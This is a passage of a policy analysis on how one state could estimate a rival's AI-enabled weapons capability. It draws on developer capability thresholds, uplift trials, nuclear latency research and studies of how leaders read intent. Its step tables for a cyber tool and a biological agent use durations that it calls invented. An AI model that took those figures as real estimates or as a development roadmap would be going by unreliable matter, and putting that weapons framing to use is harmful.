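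Declarations also rest on evidence of very different strength. In December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though every new model could reach High in cyber. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced only that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company ran more tests and concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical. In the filing for its planned share listing, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic counted its threshold for automated AI research as met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

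When a developer announces that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may mean that it has demonstrated the ability, that it can't rule the ability out, or that it expects the ability soon. A company deciding on safeguards can reasonably respond to all three in the same way, since a false alarm means some delay and some irritated customers. An intelligence service that treated all three as proof could tell its leaders that the ability exists when the company was only being cautious.

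The wording of the thresholds also changes. Anthropic's (2026) public log of its Responsible Scaling Policy records a threshold added in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. That was closer to what an intelligence service would want to know than anything in the table. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old CB-2 wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and the new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout a weapon's development. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks at least a little like a higher bar, and an analyst comparing models from before and after May would need to check which version applied.

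OpenAI had expected to revise its framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. But in late October, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still explained the latest rating by the April 2025 definitions. Terra is a cheap model that OpenAI recommends for office jobs such as entering invoices into accounting software. Its Critical declaration came only eight weeks after the first, so a warning tied to such declarations would soon become routine.

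### What a crossing does not show about a state

Developers set thresholds mainly with misuse by customers in mind, so OpenAI's High level in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern people with only basic training. A state with its own virologists and chemists could have made a known biological or chemical agent before any of these models existed, so a model that crosses either threshold adds little to the estimate of what that state can do.

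An AI model's high score on a written test does not guarantee that it will help even novices succeed in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain that too.

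The trial gives a good reason not to infer laboratory success from a test score. It does not prove that AI help is useless, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Developers have since released much stronger models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026.

State A can learn more about a state programme from tests with trained scientists. In one test, whose results thezvi quotes, Anthropic had teams work with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on scenarios, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 16 people on that scenario, 13 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work unaided would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,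 and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. The model seems to save experts a good deal of reading and computation without yet giving them plans that are likely to work.

When a model crosses a cyber threshold, that is stronger evidence of what a state can do, because the model does most of the work itself. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and the engine that runs its code. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet in an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI still rates the model Critical, and an official who read only that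 rating might well assume that no system was safe from it.

The same work can also reduce an attacker's capability. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a specialised model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI has disclosed 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed repairs. In Abbot Smith's terms, each repair reduces the net capability of every other state that had found the same flaw. State A therefore needs to know how quickly it installs repairs on its own networks, as well as how State B's models score.

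No threshold in the table measures a state's general AI research capability. The closest published measure is OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes extracts from OpenAI's safety report that identify GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model OpenAI has released at that level. But this level concerns research on AI, and a model that greatly speeds up programming could do much less for a chemist waiting on an experiment.

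### Unreleased models and silent rivals

Developers often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes notes on how it covers unreleased models. In November METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. According to thezvi, the estimate was for a model newer than the one Anthropic had just released. METR had also tested an early version of the released model that was better at AI research than the version customers received.

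Outsiders know this much because Anthropic gave METR access. A foreign government could keep such a model secret and give it only to its own scientists. Barnett thinks a secret state programme would be hard to rule out, since a country that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too. Relatively few people can advance the leading models, so he thinks outsiders might notice if a government recruited many of them at once. They would be less likely to notice if AI took over more of the research.

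A rule that counts each announced crossing as a standing warning therefore penalises openness. Suppose State B's companies declare a crossing as a precaution and draw a warning, while an equally capable State C publishes nothing and draws none. State B's government would have good reason to tell its companies to stop publishing, and if they did, State A would lose its best source on State B's models. The companies would also have less reason to declare a crossing early, although an early declaration helps everyone who has to defend against the model.

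State A could correct for this by estimating every country's capability in the same way, from its chips, its researchers and State A's own tests of whatever models it can obtain. This would be better than treating silence as suspicious, because companies keep quiet for commercial reasons, and most countries have no leading model to test and so publish no results. An announced crossing would then be a reason for State A to run its own tests promptly. Where it has no model to test, its analysts should report a wide range and say that they have no direct measurement.

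### What American agencies have published

The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, the US intelligence agencies' yearly statement of their common view, describes China as the most capable competitor of the United States in AI and reports that China aims to become the world leader by 2030. Neither the ranking nor the aim amounts to a warning about a weapon, since China could achieve that aim entirely through commercial products.

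CAISI's evaluations are narrower and easier to check because they cover named models and include scores. They are also the closest thing the US government publishes to a measurement of a rival's AI.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI systems, whose work includes assessing how far adversaries have progressed towards them. American agencies have overestimated rivals before, and a defence department has reasons to prefer a high estimate. The committee could guard against overestimates by keeping separate lists of the foreign models that someone has tested and those whose existence it infers.

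## Estimating how far the capability is from a weapon

Even if State A could measure State B's AI perfectly, its leaders would still want to know how much work it would take to turn that AI into a weapon, and how long. Governments have the most practice with this question in the nuclear field, where dozens of countries have reached latency, the ability to build a bomb, but few have built one.

### What counts as nuclear latency

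A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant also serve civilian power stations. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) divides bomb-making into three steps: obtaining the material, turning it into a weapon, and fitting the weapon to a missile or other means of delivery. Specialists widely agree that the first step is by far the hardest, so the book measures latency by a country's enrichment and reprocessing plants.

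Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) built a dataset on this basis. They searched the public record on all 69 countries that had ever run a research reactor, and listed a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants, built between 1939 and 2012 in 31 countries. Only ten of those countries later acquired nuclear weapons.

Earlier counts of latent nuclear states ranged from 5 to 69, depending on what the researchers measured. One eight-point index of general industrial and scientific capacity gave Colombia and Peru the top score for 2001, although neither could make bomb material. Sagan, a political scientist, criticises a 2005 Greenpeace claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. An index of chips, researchers and benchmark scores could be similarly misleading about how close a country is to an AI-enabled weapon.

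Analysts who measure capability by a country's plants still have to choose a cut-off. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Fuhrmann opens his chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* with this threat, but Yugoslavia had only a small reprocessing facility, and Fuhrmann and Tkach accept that some analysts would not call the country latent. In his book Fuhrmann therefore separates partial latency, the ability to make laboratory quantities of fissile material, from full latency, the ability to make enough for at least one bomb. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, thirteen countries stopped at partial latency, ten stopped at full latency and ten acquired nuclear weapons.

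In the past, an enrichment or reprocessing plant was fairly good evidence of interest in a nuclear weapon. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 countries that have had nuclear latency. Ten of them acquired the bomb, seventeen more had a weapons programme, and five had only energy programmes. But one of those five is Spain, whose government showed Henry Kissinger a study in 1973 indicating that Spain could build a bomb quickly. Even with decades of hindsight, scholars can evidently still disagree about what a latent state wanted.

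The next countries to build enrichment plants may have more innocent reasons. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that Russia has over 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and that the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium starting in 2028. Some countries are considering building their own plants in case supplies fail.

### Hedging

A state hedges when it deliberately stays latent so that it could build a weapon quickly if its leaders wanted one. Ariel Levite, who introduced the idea of nuclear hedging in 2002, meant states that could do so within a few weeks to a few years. A state can be latent without hedging, as the Netherlands is, with large enrichment plants that it has because it sells reactor fuel.

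The political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes three kinds of hedging. A technical hedger acquires the means to build a weapon without a clear plan to build one. An insurance hedger would build one if a particular danger arose, such as the loss of an ally's protection. A hard hedger prepares to build the weapon, but its leaders hold back from the final decision, often because they disagree among themselves.

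Japan is the usual example of insurance hedging. It can produce bomb material on a large scale, relies on American protection and is not known to have run a weapons programme since 1945. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, quotes an unnamed defence official who thought Japan would start building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil. Fuhrmann adds that Joe Biden, as vice president, told China's leader that Japan could build them "virtually overnight". That was probably an exaggeration, but it put pressure on China to restrain North Korea.

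Whitlark and Mehta, by contrast, describe Japan's aims as purely civilian. Both accounts could be right, because the same plants can make fuel in ordinary times and serve as insurance in a crisis. An analyst cannot tell a technical hedger from an insurance hedger by looking at the plants, because they differ in what their leaders would do in circumstances that have not arisen. On the known facts, State B has some latency, but nobody has shown that it is hedging.

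### Iran's stockpile in May 2025

Nuclear analysts can turn latency into a number. In late May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, reported that Iran held 900.8 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Just Security's *Why War?* (2025). This is about 409 kg. For highly enriched uranium, the agency's planning figure is 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon. Dividing by the enrichment level gives the amount of Iran's material needed for one weapon, and dividing the stockpile by that amount gives the number of weapons:

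25 kg ÷ 0.60 ≈ 42 kg per weapon

409 kg ÷ 42 kg ≈ 9.7 weapons' worth

Iran therefore had enough material for nine weapons and most of a tenth. In February it had 605.8 pounds, or about six and a half weapons' worth, so in three months it had added enough for roughly three more. Inspectors use the 25 kg figure by convention, and a skilled designer might need less.

Iran would first have had to enrich the uranium further, to the roughly 90 per cent usually used in weapons, but it had already done nearly all the enrichment work. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, according to SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute. Of every 1,000 atoms, about 7 are uranium-235 and the other 993 are heavier. A plant that loses none of the 7 would reach 60 per cent by removing about 988 of the heavier atoms, and 90 per cent by removing about four more.

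Breakout time runs from a decision to build a weapon until some milestone, and by 2025 Iran's had become very short. In May, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in probably less than a week. In June, the American commander for the region told the Senate that Iran could make enough for up to ten in three weeks. Both estimates cover only producing the uranium. A finished weapon would have taken longer, because Iran would still have had to shape the uranium, build the rest of the device and fit it to a missile.

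Just Security reports that officials agreed about Iran's enrichment but not about these later steps or whether Iran had decided to take them. In March the US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. In June, after President Trump publicly rejected that judgement, the director of national intelligence said that Iran could produce weapons "within weeks". The CIA's director compared Iran to a football team that had advanced 99 yards and surely meant to score. Like Grabo, he inferred intent from a build-up, and the inference had some force because Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need. But he used the same stockpile as evidence of both capability and intent.

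Inspectors concentrate on fissile material partly because producing it is both the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon and the easiest to observe. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or require large facilities, whereas a team can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory.

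### What latency does to disputes and bargaining

States may want latency because they think it protects them. Fuhrmann describes three ways it could. A latent state can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, or to build one and retaliate with it later. It can also come so close to having a bomb that an attacker cannot be sure it is still unarmed. In the early 1990s the CIA thought there was an even chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs, which may have made some American officials more cautious during the 1994 crisis.

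Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether latent states are attacked less. They added latency to an existing statistical model of which countries start militarised disputes, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Their data covered pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000. In the expanded model, a latent country was nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a dispute. Latent countries were also 77 per cent more likely to start one, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the model included active weapons programmes. Fuhrmann and Tkach found only a correlation, and they counted even a laboratory-scale plant as latency.

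Mehta and Whitlark reached a much less favourable conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), which used a different research design and looked only at violent disputes. They found that latency gave no significant protection. Latent states in their data also started more disputes and were more likely to face American sanctions. The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different outcomes, since latency could discourage threats without preventing attacks. They also disagree over whether latency makes a country more aggressive or whether active weapons programmes explain the pattern.

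In his book, Fuhrmann argues that the effect depends on what the latent state is trying to do. He measured how similarly pairs of rival countries voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. When one rival became latent, he compared the change in the pair's voting with the change in similar pairs where neither country had. He classed a programme as racing for the bomb if leaders had decided to build one, had made it a national priority with broad domestic support and did not intend to turn back. He classed all other programmes as restrained.

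The rivals' voting grew 8 to 12 per cent more similar for at least six years after a restrained state became latent, but 10 to 32 per cent less similar after a racing state became latent. Restrained latent states also had fewer international crises, while racing ones faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

UN votes measure security only indirectly, and Fuhrmann could judge each programme's aims with historical evidence that its rivals lacked at the time. Still, his results count against basing a warning on capability alone, because similar plants had opposite effects depending on the owner's aims.

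*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that a country trying to win concessions from Washington needs an intermediate amount of nuclear latency, enough that others believe it could build a bomb but not so much that they doubt its promise to stop. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) examines why this strategy worked for some states against the superpowers and failed for many others. Whitlark and Mehta cite West Germany as a success because it used its latency to bargain hard with the United States over what it would get for giving up the bomb.

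Fuhrmann thinks a state deters better the closer it is technically to a bomb, as long as it can persuade others that it is not determined to build one. Volpe agrees that a latent state has to reassure its rivals, but doubts that a state very close to a bomb can do so. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, calls latency a somewhat slippery concept but accepts that countries do seem to gain some deterrence from it.

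### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium for an analyst who wants to repeat the Iranian calculation for AI, but they are a poor one. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as methods improve, whereas the amount of uranium-235 in a given bomb design stays the same. A uranium stockpile also limits the number of weapons, because each bomb uses up its material. A government can copy a model and use it again, so an analyst cannot convert a number of chips into a number of weapons.

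AI also has no agreed quantity to divide by. The IAEA's 25 kg figure comes from the physics of a bomb and is the same for every country. The closest equivalent in AI is a dangerous-capability threshold, which each company sets for its own models and can revise.

The overlap between civilian and military AI makes the problem harder. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why AI is poorly suited to arms control. Civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often work identically, so they have low distinguishability, meaning that an observer can't easily tell them apart. To do so at all, an inspector would have to look into a country's commercial and military secrets. Nuclear technology, by contrast, occupies a narrow niche with infrastructure that outsiders can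 observe.

No inspectorate has the right to make this estimate for AI. For nuclear technology, the IAEA's *About Nuclear Fuel Cycle* describes a register of civilian plants around the world, sorted by size and by whether they are running. Independent analysts can add to it. Zhang (2026) estimates that one small Chinese enrichment plant has a capacity of 250,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes very roughly 5,000 units, so such a plant could in principle supply about fifty bombs a year. Nobody can use a photograph of a data centre to make a comparable calculation for AI weapons.

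Nuclear inspection has large gaps too. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 21 of the 31 countries had built at least one plant in secret, and that only about half of all plants were under international safeguards at the end of 2012. But State A has no inspection system at all for State B's AI.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on how many countries have the capability. Only 31 countries built an enrichment or reprocessing plant in 73 years, so an analyst who discovered such plants had a short list of suspects. Almost every advanced state has some AI research capability, so finding it doesn't narrow the list much.

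Chemical and biological weapons still require physical work after they are designed, much as a nuclear bomb does after the uranium is ready. The idea of latency therefore carries over to them fairly well, provided the analyst applies it to the whole weapon and treats AI as one contribution to it.

Allison and Herzog worry that AI will also make some of the later steps easier. Much weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down, and they think language models may increasingly replace it. They expect commercial demand to drive this, since a company that wants a model to discover drugs has to teach it a lot of chemistry and physics. They report an objection from Montgomery, another scholar of proliferation, that states often struggle to fit new technology into nuclear programmes. They reply that AI is already so common in business that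 most states will have people who know how to use it.

They express the resulting contest as a single difference:

Relative advantage = ability to hide a programme − ability to detect one

The abilities to hide and to detect a secret programme both change over time. Allison and Herzog start hiding at 20 and detection at 50, then subtract detection from hiding to get an initial score of −30, which favours the detectors. A positive score means that a proliferator is more likely to succeed in secret. In their model, hiding improves along an S-shaped curve as commercial AI advances, while detection improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. They chose the numbers for illustration and call the index a heuristic, so State A cannot use it to predict when a secret programme will become feasible. The index does show why measuring AI progress alone is not enough, because the same progress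 also helps the people who analyse satellite images and trade records.

### What State B would still have to do

A list of the steps State B has left is more useful than a single measure of latency. The durations below are invented to show how the calculation works and are not estimates of any real programme. The lists assume that State B has decided to build the weapon and takes the steps one after another.

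| Cyber tool: step remaining | Without AI (illustrative) | With AI (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a usable flaw | 90 days | 5 days |
| Write code that exploits it | 30 days | 1 day |
| Learn how the target's network is arranged | 60 days | 20 days |
| Test the tool on a copy of the network | 20 days | 4 days |
| Obtain official approval and gain access | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Total to a tool ready for use** | **210 days** | **40 days** |

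AI shortens the first two steps most. The evidence for this is fairly good, since recent models have found hundreds of previously unknown flaws and written working exploits for them. In the example, the total falls by about four-fifths to 40 days, 30 of which are spent learning about the target, getting approval and gaining access. State A might notice someone exploring its networks, but states also do this for ordinary spying, so it would be weak evidence of a planned attack. The approval step is almost invisible from outside.

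A biological agent takes longer, and a larger part of the work happens outside a computer.

| Biological agent: step remaining | Without AI (illustrative) | With AI (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose or design the agent | 12 months | 2 months |
| Make a first sample | 6 months | 5 months |
| Test whether it behaves as intended | 18 months | 14 months |
| Produce it in quantity | 12 months | 11 months |
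| Develop and test a means of delivery | 12 months | 10 months |
| **Total to a usable weapon** | **60 months** | **42 months** |

Here AI makes the design step six times as fast, but the total time falls by less than a third. The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a step takes a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, the new total is the old one multiplied by (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). Design takes a fifth of the original 60 months, so speeding up that step alone would leave 50 months, and even making it instant would leave 48.

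In the second table, testing determines how long the work takes, because living things grow and sicken at their own speed and failed experiments have to be repeated. The real evidence weakly supports this. AI saved the expert teams in Anthropic's exercise days of work on their plans, but it gave the novices in the 2025 trial no statistically significant advantage in the laboratory.

These proportions could change if robots directed by AI ran most of the experiments. Testing and production would also speed up, and the 42-month estimate would be too long. OpenAI's Critical level in biology partly covers this case, so an analyst should treat a declaration at that level as a reason to redo the whole list. A higher score on a written biology test mainly affects the first row.

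Steps can also overlap. A government in a hurry might start building a production plant before testing is finished, at the risk of wasting the money. With the figures in the AI column, doing both steps at the same time would save 11 months, more than AI saves on the design.

A method for detecting submarines would also require physical work after its discovery. State B would have to build sensors, place them across large areas of ocean and process their data quickly enough to follow moving vessels. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI could not give a state a reliable disarming first strike, partly because nobody can rehearse one under real conditions. Relying on the method in a war would therefore be a gamble for State B's leaders. State A's navy could not be sure that they would refuse to take it, so it would want to begin countermeasures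 while State B was still placing the sensors.

For the biological agent, State A can compare its evidence with each row. It knows that State B has models that could help with the design, but it has no evidence that State B has made or tested a sample, built a production line or worked on delivery. For the cyber tool, it knows that State B could probably complete the steps in the first two rows within days. An honest report would give leaders these two findings separately, each with a range of durations explicitly counted from the day State B decides to build.

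## Looking for evidence of intent

The durations in State A's report all start on the day State B decides to build a weapon. State A's leaders will want to know whether State B has already decided, so the analyst has to write the separate paragraph on intentions that Kehm proposed.

### What the evidence looks like

Analysts rarely get direct proof of a decision, so they rely mostly on six kinds of sign, all of which a peaceful programme can also produce.

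| Sign | Why it suggests a weapon | How a peaceful programme could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| An order or authorisation | Someone with the power to start a weapons programme has done so | Leaders also order feasibility studies and contingency plans that they never use |
| Military control of a project | Armed forces mostly pay for things they expect to use | They also pay for vaccines, logistics, weather forecasting and the defence of their own networks |
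| Secrecy that the stated purpose does not need | The owner may be hiding the real purpose | Companies hide promising drugs from competitors, and security teams hide a software flaw until they have repaired it |
| Work on delivery | A weapon has to reach a target, and most research does not | Makers of inhaled medicines and crop sprayers use some of the same equipment, and companies hire testers to break into their networks |
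| Doctrine | Officers have planned how they would use the weapon | Staffs also plan for an enemy's use of it, and write speculative papers about weapons nobody has |
| Public statements | Leaders sometimes announce what they want | Leaders also boast, bluff and play to audiences at home |

An order is the best evidence of intent and the hardest to obtain. American agencies judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb, partly because they had found no order to build one. But when analysts find no order, they can seldom tell whether none exists or they have failed to intercept it.

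Among the other signs, work on delivery is probably the most telling for a biological or chemical weapon, because a vaccine maker has no use for a bomb casing. It is less telling for a cyber tool, since a spy and an attacker get into a network in much the same way. Secrecy is weak evidence of intent for anything involving AI, because most leading developers guard their best models closely and would do so even if no government had ever thought of using them for weapons.

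Two of the signs, secrecy and military involvement, also overlap. Armed forces routinely keep most of their projects secret, so a secret military laboratory is closer to one sign of intent than two.

### How leaders and intelligence services have read intent

The same sign of intent can persuade one official but not another. Yarhi-Milo studied how this happened when the Carter administration assessed the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, when the second Reagan administration did so from 1985 to 1988, and when the British government assessed Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials.

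She used the cases to test three explanations. One is that observers infer a rival's intent from changes in its armed forces. Another is that they look at actions with serious consequences for the state that takes them, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty, because a state is unlikely to do these things just to mislead. Her own explanation, the selective attention thesis, is that leaders notice what is vivid or fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, usually the rival's military inventory.

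Carter's advisers disagreed from early on. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, gave him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet military capabilities, although Brzezinski could have cited Moscow's military buildup to support his hawkish view. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, judged the same Soviet interventions in Africa to be opportunism within acceptable limits.

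Carter wavered until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which he said changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his presidency. The reason seems to have been partly personal. He had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna six months earlier and thought they had reached an understanding, so he took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult. Vance had no such reaction and still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

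The intelligence agencies, meanwhile, were arguing about Soviet strength. The CIA thought the Soviet Union was opportunistic and the military agencies thought it was expansionist, but they all inferred its intentions from its forces. The agencies that thought those forces were stronger expected more aggression. George Tenet, a later CIA director, admitted that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

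In the second case, two events in the spring of 1988 persuaded Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, that Soviet aims had changed. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and an independent judiciary. Both required sacrifice, but Reagan gave at least as much weight to some acts that required little. He had come to like Gorbachev over four summits, and was impressed when people he had named to Gorbachev received permits to leave the Soviet Union. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until late 1987, gave no weight to either kind of act.

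The agencies overestimated Soviet forces throughout the 1980s. They were also slower than Reagan to change their view of Gorbachev, and treated his initiatives as tactics until mid-1989. Five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they were still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

Neville Chamberlain also trusted his personal impressions. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, he told his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of Chamberlain's ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the settlement in eastern Europe. He based this conclusion largely on reading what Hitler and his officials told the German public.

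Yarhi-Milo does not judge who was right, because that would require knowing what the Soviet and German leaders really intended. All her cases involve Western democracies assessing dictatorships. Still, personal contact helped reassure Reagan about Gorbachev and Chamberlain about Hitler, so it can't be a very reliable guide to intent.

Her finding about intelligence services matters more for AI. An agency that spends its money on testing models and counting chips will be tempted to infer State B's intentions from test scores and chip counts. State A could reduce this risk by having the paragraph on intentions written by someone who has not seen the capability estimate. That analyst would miss some context, but could not use the same laboratory as evidence of both capability and intent.

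### Experiments on reading a rival

Experimenters can vary one thing at a time, which historians cannot do with the events of 1938. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran a survey experiment on the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. They asked members of the public in China and the United States about the other country. The answers in both countries fitted this pattern, more strongly in China.

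The experiment also tested a popular remedy, asking people to see things from the other side. This significantly changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation. One plausible reason is that someone who already thinks a rival is hostile will imagine a hostile point of view. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review of behavioural research on Chinese and American judgement, Abbe (2026) is similarly cautious about empathy as a cure for misperception.

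Power seems to make people more fearful. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy reports experiments in the United States and China in which people who imagined leading a powerful state saw a proliferating neighbour as more threatening. A survey of Russian elites and a large collection of American Cold War documents gave similar results. He argues that this happens because a sense of power makes people rely more on gut feeling. If he is right, the country with the best AI may be especially prone to overrate the threat from the country in second place.

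Survey respondents are not intelligence analysts, but Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found that scholars had exaggerated the difference between the two groups. In a study by Kertzer, Yarhi-Milo and Renshon, members of Israel's parliament disagreed about how credible a rival's costly signals were. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims, or in this case one that is merely bluffing, would lose too much by imitating. The members' general outlook on foreign policy explained the disagreement, and their military or political experience did not.

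Working in a group may not help either. In an experiment by Kertzer and three colleagues, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when new information arrived. Resolve, the willingness to stand firm, isn't the same as hostile intent. But committees write national intelligence estimates, and a committee that starts out suspicious of State B may be hard to persuade otherwise. Similarly, in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory version of the security dilemma, attempts at reassurance depended heavily on how much trust already existed.

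### Taking leaders at their word

Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect, and analysts have long tended to discount them. Bick and Potter (2026) argue in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* that analysts now discount them too much. In the summer of 2021, Vladimir Putin published a long essay on the historical unity of Russians and Ukrainians. It worried American officials, but they did not conclude that he was preparing a large invasion until that autumn, once they had specific intelligence about his plans. Russian officials had also signalled repeatedly before 2015 that they would not accept the collapse of the Syrian government, but Washington did not foresee that Russia would join the war directly.

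The Chinese example is closer to AI. Throughout the 2010s, China's leaders called for self-reliance in computer chips and AI. Foreign analysts widely dismissed these calls because they thought China would not bear the cost. It did, and Chinese companies went on to make fairly advanced chips at home.

Bick and Potter accept that discounting leaders' statements was often defensible. Nationalist talk is constant, and an intelligence service with limited staff does not want a rival's speeches to determine what it investigates. Leaders also lie, especially about what they will do next. Putin assured Barack Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea, and a few days before sending troops into Ukraine, he told the German chancellor that he would pull them back. Bick and Potter therefore suggest using statements as evidence of long-term aims, and trusting them much less on timing and means. They think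 statements matter more than they used to because more states now depend on a single leader, whose words increasingly serve as commitments to the elites who keep him in power.

The British case fits Bick and Potter's distinction rather well. Vansittart relied on what Hitler told Germans about his aims, while Chamberlain relied on what Hitler told him he would do next. But in most of their examples, leaders did what they had said they would. To judge how much weight a threat deserves, an analyst would also need to know how many similar threats were never carried out.

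For AI-enabled weapons, statements are most useful when a government has no reason to hide its aim. A president might boast about finding submarines, but one who wanted biological weapons would have every reason to keep quiet, because nearly every state has joined the treaty banning them. State A learns very little when State B's president promises to lead the world in AI, because so many presidents promise the same.

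### Why civilian and military AI look alike

Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use technology helps explain why intent is so hard to read from AI itself. They classify a technology by its distinguishability, meaning how easily its military and civilian uses can be told apart, and by its integration, meaning how far it runs through the civilian economy and the armed forces. Distinguishability determines how closely an inspector has to look, and integration determines how much else the inspector would see. The table adds missiles and warships as illustrations.

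| | Little integration | Deep integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Agreements are easiest, because outsiders can check from a distance and there is little else to expose. Satellites could count long-range missile silos. | Agreements are possible if outsiders can check without going inside. A battleship looks nothing like a freighter, even if one shipyard builds both. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements need intrusive inspection, but the secrets at risk are few. Inspectors can enter an enrichment plant without seeing the rest of the economy. | Agreements are hardest, because inspectors have to look closely and would see a great deal of everything else. |

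Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the last of these cells, which they call an arms control "dead zone". The introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues also uses the term. AI's deep integration is hard to dispute, because the same models write software for banks and armies. Its distinguishability is more debatable, since it is low while a model is designing a poison but much higher once a factory is filling shells with the poison.

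It is also unclear whether military AI must remain hard to distinguish from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to rich markets. This could work for systems that armed forces use openly, but it would do less to expose a secret weapons programme, which could run an unmarked commercial model.

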